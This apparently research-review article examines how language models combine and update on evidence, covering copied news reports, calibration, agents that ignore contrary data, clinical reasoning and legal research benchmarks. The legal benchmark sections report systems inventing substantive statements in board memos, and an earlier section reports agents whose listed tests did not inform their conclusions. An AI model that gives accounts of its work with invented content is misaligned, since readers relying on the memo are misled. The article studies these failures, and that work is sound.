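The starting belief also matters. If the owner had thought the chance was only 10%, the first report would have raised it to 31%. An adviser who says "80%" in both cases has read the report correctly but ignored how unlikely the claim was beforehand.

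### Copies that look like confirmation

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether language models can weigh reports that are neither independent nor copies of each other. In each of 2,976 invented cases, two sources gave three reports each on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied how strongly errors were correlated among reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0, the reports err independently, and at 1, they are copies. The prompt explained all of this, so each case had one correct probability that the answer was yes.

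The table shows what three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the weight that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

| Correlation between the reports | Correct weight, in single reports | Correct belief, starting from 50% | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% | 2.9 |

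Haiku gave the reports too much weight at every level, and treated three copies almost as three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right in the two middle rows, where no simple rule such as "count everything" or "count each source once" gives the answer. Opus and Sol may have done better partly because they were allowed to reason before answering and the two smaller models were not.

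That result counts strongly against the view that language models cannot weigh evidence at all. But the models had already been told how the reports depended on one another, so the result is partly about their ability to do arithmetic.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. When Shao and colleagues did this, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly. When the reports were independent, this discarded good evidence and moved their answers about 21 percentage points (root mean square) away from the correct ones. The same instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. A vendor who adds this rule to a product's standing instructions could therefore make a good model worse.

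Real documents rarely come with an account of where they got their facts. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles. Most of the copies they examined were agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. They then gave four models false claims about invented people and recorded how often each model accepted a claim as true.

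| Model | One report | Three reprints from different outlets | Three reprints and a note that they are one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models' mistake is in the difference between the columns. They can't be faulted for believing a false claim, because they had no way to check it, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Reprints greatly changed the answers of the two small models, which then ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance.

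Gemini 2.5 Pro's zero looks like an overcorrection because the models had to answer "true" or "false". When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro was unsure about 89% of the claims with a single report and about all the claims with the note. The note therefore had roughly the right effect, since one story should count for as much as one report.

Rewording makes copies much harder to spot. Three differently worded reports convinced Gemini 2.5 Pro every time, and still did so 36% of the time when a note said they were rewrites of one story. The researchers' text-comparison software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Checking whether a later article named any new people or places worked better, but it recognised only 17% of the articles that real newsrooms had derived from a shared source.

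A firm can create the same problem by asking several agents for a second opinion. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents with the same underlying model, document collection or search tool may supply much less independent information than their three separate answers appear to provide. If they all read the same blog post on Ohio contracts, their agreement counts as roughly one report.

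### Probabilities that rank well and score badly

A stated probability is useful to a client only if it means what it says. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% turn out to be true. The Brier score measures the overall quality of such forecasts as the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

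$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 without knowing anything. Ranking true claims above false ones doesn't guarantee a better score. If half the claims are true, and a model gives every true claim a 30% probability and every false one 10%, it separates them perfectly but still scores $(0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25$.

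Leading models have a milder version of this problem with biological evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses 96,000 test cases built from published experiments. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, involving similar drugs or other cells, but not the experiment that settles the hypothesis. It then states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

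Claude Opus 5 gave a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet neither model's Brier score was significantly better than the score from answering 50% every time, mainly because their probabilities were too low. This comparison is slightly unfair because Igoe and colleagues had arranged for exactly half the hypotheses to be true. But when they told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the models got worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

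The researchers also measured how much weight models gave to each finding by comparing the stated probability before and after it. On average, the models raised the probability after supporting results, lowered it after contrary ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones, but their changes were too large. The researchers summarise this with a slope $\beta$, which is the justified change in log-odds divided by the change the model made. A calibrated model has a slope of 1. Qwen3, an open-weight model, had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, and the leading models had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89. With a slope of 0.13, a finding that takes the model from 50% to 80% should on average have taken it to about 55%.

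Training helped a great deal. Igoe and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 according to the Brier score of its forecasts:

$$r = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

This reward is highest on average when the model outputs the probability it actually estimates, so exaggerating lowers the average reward. The slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89. A version that outputs only a number, trained on a related score, reached a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked hypotheses better than either commercial model, but it still changed its estimates too much in response to single findings.

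Better probabilities also helped in choosing which experiment to run next. Igoe and colleagues wrote a procedure that uses the trained model's probabilities to calculate which experiment should reduce uncertainty most. The first experiment it chose yielded about 2.5 times as much information as one chosen by the best commercial model. When they asked the trained model to choose directly, it had no such advantage. An agent deciding which question to ask a client may need the same kind of calculation.

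These gains did not transfer fully to new subjects. When the researchers trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. An AI legal adviser would probably need training on legal outcomes, which are scarce because many disputes settle before a court decides them.

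### Evidence that contradicts the answer

A research agent gathers its own evidence, and some of that evidence should lead it to abandon its first idea. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to infer the answer from test results, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a sample by adding reagents and watching for changes.

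The researchers then examined the written reasoning from some of the runs. In 68% of these, the agent obtained a result but didn't use it. In 53%, it proposed a hypothesis but never tested it. In 26%, it revised a belief because of contrary evidence, and in 71% it never updated a belief. Giving agents the first steps of a successful run didn't help with the investigative work. They improved only when the researchers supplied nearly the whole solution.

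These widely quoted figures are easy to misread. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% is the share of 619 tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, so a single neglected reading in a long experiment counts. The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent's first hypothesis was correct and needed no revision. Agents neglected evidence most often on the procedural tasks, in 82% of runs. The best agents still scored almost perfectly on those tasks when the instructions were detailed, so neglecting a result often did no harm.

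The evidence has other weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, and people checked only 25 of them, agreeing with about 96% of the labels. A model that took account of a result without writing that it had done so would be counted as ignoring it. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which newer models have overtaken. No group of chemists did the same tasks, so it is hard to say how bad 68% is. Ríos-García and colleagues have still identified a real danger for users, because the tests an agent lists may not have improved its conclusion.

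A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made three versions of the data:

1. In one version they shuffled and renamed things without affecting the answer.
2. In another they removed the evidence for the correct answer.
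3. In the last they reversed the evidence, so that it supported a different option.

The researchers confirmed every edit with a statistical check and ran the same agents on all the versions. Agents running on Claude models got 95% of the original questions right. They got 83% right even with no data, so most of the correct answers could have come from memory.

In one run, the researchers had deleted PECAM1, the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, from the data. The agent noted that it was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". When the researchers removed the evidence, the Claude agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Only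 41% of runs passed the full test, which required a correct answer on the original data, some reaction when the evidence was removed, and the opposite answer when it was reversed.

In this test, as in the one where researchers swapped two observers' track records, agents did not always act on the problems they noticed. The most accurate agents were not the most responsive to the data. Claude Sonnet 5 got every original question right but passed the full test in 31% of runs, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 got 87% right and passed in 56%.

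Agents can have good reason to keep their original answer when the data contradict it. If a spreadsheet lists a well-known marker of blood-vessel cells as active only in nerve cells, a sensible biologist suspects an error in the spreadsheet. But the biologist would also point out the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one. Elimination can also be reasonable when the options are fixed and one of them must be right.

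Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs in which the agents followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but what they already knew about the genes had probably been overriding it. This explanation is not proven, because hiding the names also removes other clues.

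Legal agents may face the same conflict. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of leases in which the landlord repairs the roof. If an oddly worded clause on page 31 of a client's lease makes the tenant responsible, the agent has to follow that clause instead of the usual pattern. An agent that can't do this would still be right about ordinary leases, so clients with those leases would never discover the weakness.

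### Patients whose condition changes

Medical schools have long tested this skill in people with script concordance tests. The test-taker reads about a patient and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then learns a new fact and judges how much it strengthens or weakens the case for the proposal. The score depends on how closely the answers match those of a panel of experienced doctors. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues, who gave ten language models 750 such questions. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 68%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the question sets, but did worse than senior trainees and fully qualified specialists.

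The models tended to choose the extreme answers, and they often failed to recognise when a new fact should make no difference. Training a model to reason didn't reliably help. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, although it usually beat GPT-4o on medical tests. All these models are now old, and the test measures agreement with a panel, which can be wrong. But Igoe and colleagues found overreaction in much newer models when they judged them against real outcomes, so the problem probably persists.

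In other clinical experiments, models changed their conclusions too little. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) recorded a diagnosis at six points in each of 181 cases. Of 630 wrong diagnoses, 572 were still wrong at the next point. Even when a new fact had arrived, 272 of 330 stayed wrong. Some of those facts may not have been decisive, so a diagnosis that stayed wrong was not necessarily a failure to update.

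Both tendencies appear in a study of intensive-care records. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked small open models to estimate at several points in a patient's stay whether the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When the model could see its own previous estimate, the new one was less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. When the researchers kept the patient's data fixed and raised the previous estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 percentage points.

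The same model also reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news. A sharp deterioration in breathing raised the estimated risk by 45 points, and a matching improvement lowered it by 26. Some of that gap arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but for large changes the gap remained after the researchers corrected for this. Caution is reasonable because missing a deterioration is worse than a false alarm, but it belongs in the treatment decision rather than the risk estimate. A doctor who adds a safety margin to an estimate that already contains one will overtreat. The model correctly gave little weight to repeated information, which changed its estimate by less than one point on average.

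The main model in this study had only 8 billion parameters, and its estimates were barely better than chance at identifying the patients who later needed a ventilator. Zeng and Zhang found the harmful effect of earlier estimates in all eight models they tried. The largest of these had 32 billion parameters, and none was close to the leading commercial models.

Together, the experiments suggest that models overreact to new evidence when a question is open and underreact when they already have an answer, either from training or from an earlier turn. No single experiment has tested this directly. If it is right, the order of a conversation matters. A patient who asks an agent for a diagnosis first and mentions an important symptom later may get worse advice than one who mentions everything at the start.

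### Declining to answer

Sometimes the right response to the evidence is to give no answer yet. How sure an adviser needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that suing would gain the café owner $30,000 if she won and cost her $20,000 if she lost. If $p$ is her chance of winning, suing is worthwhile on average when

$$30{,}000\,p > 20{,}000\,(1 - p)$$

which means when $p$ is above 40%. An agent that put strong cases at 30% and weak ones at 10% would rank its clients' claims perfectly and tell all of them not to sue. If the agent can't say which side of 40% her case falls on, it should tell her so and say what information would settle the matter.

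One way to test the critics' claim that a model's expressions of doubt are only wording is to compare its stated confidence in right and wrong answers. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) had 12 models answer 1,965 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Even the most accurate models were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, which gives the critics some support for those models. The newer results from Igoe and colleagues are better. A model's probabilities ranked true hypotheses above false ones three times in four, so they must carry some information.

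Models also express doubt much more often when the answer format allows it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of single unconfirmed reports when it had to say "true" or "false", but 11% when it could say "unsure". Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient" to their questions. This more than halved how often the Claude agents kept an answer after the evidence for it was gone, and didn't change their accuracy on the intact data. It didn't help with the reversed data, where the evidence was sufficient and supported a different answer.

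Waiting for enough evidence can matter as much as doubt. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), models received the facts of a case one at a time and chose when to submit a diagnosis from a list of ten. Many submitted before the facts were sufficient. For cases in which an early diagnosis was wrong, the researchers then showed the models the remaining evidence they had needed. With that evidence, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first in between 49% and 78% of these cases, depending on the model. In some cases, a single further fact would have been enough. The models could often interpret the evidence but stopped gathering it too soon.

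Studies differ on how well models perform early in a case, when information is limited. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models did well with full information but poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 outperformed doctors on difficult cases, including real ones from an emergency department, and the benefit may be greatest early in care. Both findings can be true because doctors also struggle with limited information, so a model may be more accurate than the doctor on duty and still be wrong too often to act on without another test.

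### From test questions to a client's file

Experiments like these can make agents look better or worse than they would be in practice. Opus 5.5 combined dependent reports almost perfectly because the prompt described the dependence. In a client's file, the agent would have to work out for itself that an e-mail, a witness statement and a manager's memo all come from the same telephone call. It may also have to consider whether two witnesses agreed on a story beforehand. Metales and colleagues offer no defence against sources that coordinate without copying each other, and none of these experiments used court evidence.

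On the other hand, the researchers often forced a choice that a working agent could avoid by asking a question. Zhang and Li also deliberately made their data contradict well-established biology. Ordinary data rarely contradict it, so an agent that sticks to the textbook answer will usually be right. The risk of error is greatest for clients with unusual circumstances, and many people seek advice because their circumstances are unusual. A law firm could measure this risk by taking a closed case, reversing the content of the document that decided it, and checking whether the agent's memo changes.

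Developers can also make agents record what changed their conclusions. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) required an agent to enter each hypothesis in a register with a starting probability. The agent could change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and certifying that the evidence was sound. It could mark a hypothesis as supported only at 80% or above, and as refuted only at 20% or below. In one case, the agent entered a hypothesis at 35%, and a contrary result lowered it to 16%.

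Without the register, an agent on the same model, GPT-5.5, spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating a change of belief. With the register, the agent regularly moved from a test to a result and then to a new probability. Takahara and Mizoguchi ran each version only three times, and they compared how the agents worked rather than how often they were right. The register makes changes of belief visible, but the agent chooses each new probability itself, so the change may be too large or too small.

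Zeng and Zhang tried a stricter rule on their intensive-care estimates, accepting a revision only when the patient's breathing measurements had changed in a way that supported it. This left fewer but more reliable revisions, whereas telling the model to look at the evidence first had not solved the problem. Such a rule requires an objective measurement to check revisions against, which medical agents will often have but legal agents usually won't.

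In Takahara and Mizoguchi's experiments, every hypothesis that started above 70% confidence ended up marked as supported. Either the agent was an excellent judge of its own first ideas or it didn't test them hard enough, and we can't tell which from the register. A lawyer reading such a record should check most carefully the claims the agent was sure of from the start.

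## Legal advice: deciding which authority governs

In law, formal rules largely determine how much weight an adviser should give a source. An Ohio Supreme Court ruling on state law binds the state's lower courts, even if its reasoning is poor and a law professor has explained the matter better. Rulings also don't add up the way independent reports do. Ten trial judges who disagree with that court don't outweigh it, even though ten independent witnesses could easily outweigh one.

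### What an Ohio judge has to follow

The café owner's agent first has to determine which jurisdiction's law applies. California courts refuse to enforce almost any clause that keeps a former employee from joining a rival, but the Ohio Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that a judge may narrow an unreasonable clause to a reasonable one and enforce that.

The 1975 ruling is binding authority in Ohio, so lower courts there must follow it. A California ruling is only persuasive authority, which an Ohio judge may consider or ignore. The agent also has to check that each authority is still good law, because a later court may have overruled it or a legislature may have changed the rule. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission issued a nationwide ban on most such clauses, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect. An agent that found only the announcement of the ban would wrongly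 tell the café owner that her clause would soon be unenforceable.

Sometimes the authorities conflict. Ohio has twelve regional courts of appeals, and a ruling from one doesn't bind the others. If two of them disagree about how long is too long for a café manager, the agent has to find out which region would hear the case and whether the court there has taken a side. If it hasn't, the agent can't look up the answer and has to predict what the court would do by comparing the facts of the two cases with the owner's.

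### Questions written by practising lawyers

*Legal Research Bench* (2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tests agents on this kind of work. Practising lawyers wrote its 413 questions on US law, based on research they do for clients. Vals AI bases its results on 208 of these, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The agents have up to three hours per question, and can search the web and CourtListener, a free case-law database, and extract passages from what they find.

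In a published example, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. Both trailers break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company stops paying. One agent concluded that the haulage company could not stop paying and that the finance company was not responsible for the defects. It found that Virginia's commercial code treats the deal as a finance lease, under which a business must keep paying once it has accepted the goods. It added that the payment clause would hold even if a court classified the deal differently, citing a 2011 decision from Iowa. A Virginia judge might well find the Iowa decision persuasive but would be free to reject it, and someone who checked only that the citation was genuine would miss this.

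The lawyers who wrote each question also listed the elements that a correct answer must contain, which range from 1 to 31 per question and average 9.35. A language model, GPT-5.4, checks each answer against its list and passes it only if it contains every element. The all-pass score is the share of answers that pass. Vals AI also reports a partial-credit score, the share of available points earned, with more points for more important elements. It prefers the all-pass score because a partly correct legal answer can seem sound while omitting something critical.

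In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with an all-pass score of 55.3% and a partial-credit score of 90.6%. By November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it.

| Model | All-pass score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
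| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1% | $21.61 | 77 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | $10.58 | 25 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.9% | $4.90 | 24 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 20.7% | $1.10 | 4 minutes |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads by one question, with 116 passes against 115. Agents improved quickly in the first half of the year, but the top score has hardly moved since August. The newest models in the table are not always the best. GPT-6 Sol, which followed the observers' track records perfectly in the binder experiment, passes fewer than three questions in ten. Using a source's reliability when the prompt states it is apparently a small part of legal research.

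### 91% of the points and 55% of the passes

Claude Opus 5's two scores fit together once we work out how well its failed answers did. Passing answers earn all their points, so if $f$ is the average share of points earned by the 44.7% that failed,

$$0.553 + 0.447 f = 0.906$$

which gives $f \approx 0.79$. A typical failed answer therefore contained most of what the lawyers required and lacked perhaps two elements out of nine. In the café owner's case, the memo might state Ohio's test correctly and apply it to her facts, but not mention that a judge could shorten the two years to one.

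The scores also tell us something about how the omissions are distributed. If every element had an independent 90.6% chance of being in the answer, an answer with the average number of elements would pass with probability

$$0.906^{9.35} \approx 0.40$$

Opus 5 passed 55%. Some of the difference arises because the lists vary in length and an agent is much more likely to complete a short one. The rest suggests that the agent's omissions are concentrated in some questions, while it gets others entirely right. For a law firm, that is better than the same number of omissions scattered across all its memos, provided the firm can tell which answers are incomplete.

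The area of law gives some indication of whether an agent will answer correctly. Averaged over all the models on the leaderboard, the pass rate is 48.8% for health law and 15.9% for family law, where the best model passed only 10 of 22 questions. Vals AI found that agents do better at working out how regulations fit together than at interpreting a statute or applying precedents to facts. That may explain the gap, since agencies set out much of health law in detailed rules, while family courts have wide discretion. The café owner's question would count as business law, where the average is 30.7% and the best score is 62.8%.

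Some of the failures are probably grading errors. Vals AI compared GPT-5.4's marks with the majority view of three legal experts, and they agreed 87.4% of the time. Individual experts agreed with the majority 83.4% of the time, so GPT-5.4 is a reasonable choice of grader. But under all-pass scoring, a grader that wrongly rejected only 2% of elements would fail about 17% of perfect answers of average length. A score of 100% may therefore be impossible for any agent or lawyer.

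### When the authorities conflict

Vals AI labelled the questions that require an agent to reconcile authorities, for example by comparing jurisdictions or resolving conflicting precedents. Across 14 models, the pass rate on these questions was 20.7%, compared with 28.4% overall, and all 14 did worse on them than on the other questions. But on questions about whether a rule is still good law or how it has changed over time, the pass rate was 27.3%, close to the overall rate.

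When a court overrules a decision, it says so in a document that the agent can find by searching. But if the agent has to choose between two appeal courts that have never mentioned each other, it won't find a document that explains how.

An agent that relied on wording would also fail in this way, because conflicting decisions about the same kind of clause use much the same words. This supports the critics, but only weakly, because reconciling authorities is hard for people too. The 14 models are also older, and the gap was small for the best of them. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 40% of the reconciliation questions and 44% of all questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 31% and 42%. The gap may be even smaller for the current leaders, but Vals AI's breakdown doesn't cover them.

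### What a legal search index adds

OpenAI's launch figures for Astra for Law seem to separate finding the law from reasoning about it. OpenAI reported that the product passed 54.0% of Legal Research Bench, while the same GPT-6 Astra model with ordinary web search passed 38.7%. Because the model was the same, a limit on its reasoning ability doesn't explain the gap of about 15 questions in every 100. A lawyer reading the weaker answers could easily have blamed their faults on bad judgment.

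Astra for Law has its own settings and instructions for legal analysis as well as the search index, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% in Vals AI's own run even though it could search CourtListener, which supplies the case law in OpenAI's index, so access to the cases evidently wasn't enough. The improvement must have come from a better way of searching them, the statutes and regulations that OpenAI added, the instructions, or some combination of these.

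Using only the ordinary tools, Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Astra for Law, so a specialist index isn't the only way to reach this level. Even with its index, 46% of Astra for Law's answers failed, so an index doesn't fix the larger problem.

On November 17, OpenAI released an update, Astra for Law 6.2. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) ranks it first on a different legal test but calls it "a top performer" on Legal Research Bench, which suggests it didn't come first there. OpenAI also invited every ChatGPT Enterprise customer to request access, so more of the product's memos may now go to people who aren't lawyers.

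### Statutes with the dates changed

Better search helps only if the agent notices when a document it has found is wrong. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested this in law and medicine with seven models. For law, they used 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts, one of which repeals, corrects, extends or otherwise affects the other. For medicine, they used questions from a standard set of exam cases. Each model answered three times:

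1. It first answered from memory, without any documents.
2. It then answered with helpful documents, which were the two acts in law and background notes in medicine.
3. Finally, it answered with versions of those documents that the researchers had altered to mislead it.

The legal alterations changed such things as the date a rule took effect or the places it covered. None of them stated a wrong answer outright, and the prompt allowed the models to disregard material that looked misleading. These are the results for three of the seven:

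| Share of correct answers | Law: memory | Law: helpful | Law: misleading | Medicine: memory | Medicine: helpful | Medicine: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% | 87% | 90% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% | 84% | 86% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% | 63% | 64% | 12% |

Helpful documents greatly raised the models' legal scores but barely raised their medical scores. This fits how the two fields differ. The human body is much the same in every country and changes slowly, so a model can learn medicine once, but a regulation's requirements depend on its text and on how later acts affected it. The models were also good at working out those effects when given the right documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 99% of the questions about implicit repeal, in which a newer act displaces an older one without explicitly repealing it.

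Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are especially prone to relying on false authority in law, but their results don't support this very well. When given misleading documents, three of the seven models scored lower in law than in medicine, while the other four, all of them small, scored lower in medicine.

Following the altered acts may not be a mistake, either. A lawyer whose copy of a regulation says that it expired in 2021 will advise that it has expired. In the gene experiments described earlier, researchers marked agents down for sticking to what they remembered when the data had changed, but here the models lost marks for following the changed text. The design also put law at a disadvantage, because the researchers wanted legal questions that nobody could settle without the source documents, whereas a medical question describes the patient, and the model can compare that description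 with the notes. These models also couldn't look up the official text, as a working agent could.

GPT-OSS 20B answered 88% of the legal questions correctly when given the genuine acts, but only 36% when a fifth of the passages were altered. A firm whose database contains a few outdated statutes may get confident advice based on them.

The study also gives a good reason to distrust multiple-choice law exams. On three standard sets of law questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right option 65% of the time on average when it was given only the options, without the question. On medical questions, it did so 52% of the time. Legal Research Bench avoids this problem because the agents have to write their own answers.

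### Work for a partner

The start-up Harvey has built a test that is closer to a junior lawyer's daily work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of practice. Each consists of an instruction, averaging 50 words, and a folder of documents, some of which are irrelevant. In one task, a client is buying a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the contracts that would be affected by a change of owner, rate the risks and write a memo for the board. Harvey hid nine legal issues in the folder and checks the memo against 57 criteria.

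Here too, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because one missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal has closed. That argument is persuasive for a board memo, but the standard is harsher than everyday practice, in which a partner who spots an omission sends the draft back.

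Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies the test to 120 private tasks and uses three language models as judges. It adds a check for hallucinations. If a memo contains an invented statement that would mislead the reader on a point of substance, it gets no credit, however many criteria it meets.

| System | Criteria met | Serious inventions per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
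| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than any other system near the top of the leaderboard, but it also invents far more. A firm that chose its agent by the share of criteria met would have picked the one most likely to present something false to its board. OpenAI's recent models leave out slightly more and invent almost nothing. Their omissions may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra does poorly on Legal Research Bench, where one omission is enough to fail.

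Vals AI ran Harvey's private tasks separately, without the hallucination check. In its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon passed 27.1% of tasks and met 96.3% of criteria. The software and judges were different, so these results aren't comparable with those in the table. On Harvey's public tasks, which now number 1,749, the best score in Mercor's *Harvey LAB* is 27.4%.

Failures cluster on these tasks as well. Harvey's original set has about 60 criteria per task. If Gemini 4 Argon met each criterion independently with a probability of 96.3%, it would pass about 10% of tasks, but it passed 27%.

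Harvey's test provides little evidence about how well an agent chooses between authorities, because the folder is supposed to contain everything the agent needs. Vals AI also ran the test without internet access, so Astra for Law's search index should matter less here. The product still scored almost six points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a difference of only about seven tasks out of 120, which could be luck. If it isn't, the legal instructions account for some of the difference.

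### How the tools outscored lawyers

AI tools had outscored lawyers in an earlier test. For Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, lawyers from a US firm answered 200 research questions over two weeks, using any resources except generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, answered the same questions. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The four AI tools scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

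Half the marks were for accuracy, 40% for the authorities cited and 10% for presentation. Suppose an answer reaches the right conclusion but leaves out a minor point. It gets two of the three points for accuracy. If it cites valid cases from a court that doesn't bind this one, it gets two of three for authority. With full marks for presentation, its score is

$$0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.1 = 0.70$$

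An adviser who answered every question this way would beat the lawyers' 69%. If the missing point were a required element each time, the same adviser would score zero on a test that gives credit only when every required element is present. Outscoring lawyers in 2025 is therefore consistent with failing almost half of a stricter test in 2026.

The lawyers also lost marks for being brief. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers gave the basic rule and one court ruling but didn't explain the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI tools explained the exceptions at length and scored between 80% and 100%. Vals AI thinks lawyers tend to write shorter, more commercial answers. Some clients would prefer that, but a trade association covered by one of the exceptions would not.

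Another question asked about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers scored 100% and the tools between 3% and 80%. The lawyers recognised that the question concerned the sale of securities, while the tools either took it to be about property or found the wrong provisions. The words fit both readings, but a lawyer who works with investment funds would hardly notice the property one.

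The test was easier than real work in one respect, because every question said which jurisdiction's law to search, such as California's. The tools therefore didn't have to decide which law applied, the step where the café owner's agent might go wrong. But one question named the wrong jurisdiction by accident, and the lawyers and three of the four tools noticed and answered under the correct law. Vals AI discarded the question, but it is a small piece of evidence that those three tools weren't just following the prompt.

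On questions involving more than one jurisdiction, the lawyers and every AI tool except ChatGPT scored lower, by 14 points on average. There were only 14 such questions, but the result suggests that lawyers also find it hard to reconcile the laws of different places.

The choice of products probably makes the tools look better than they are. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that key vendors did not take part and that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one of the vendors that stayed is its customer. The lawyers all came through a single firm, so they may not be typical either. On the other hand, the tested tools date from July 2025 and are far behind today's.

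Legal Research Bench has no lawyers' score to compare with its 55%. If lawyers answered its questions as briefly as they did in 2025, many of their answers would probably fail. The low all-pass scores are a good reason for a lawyer to check an agent's memo, but they don't show that the lawyer would have written a better one.

### People without a lawyer

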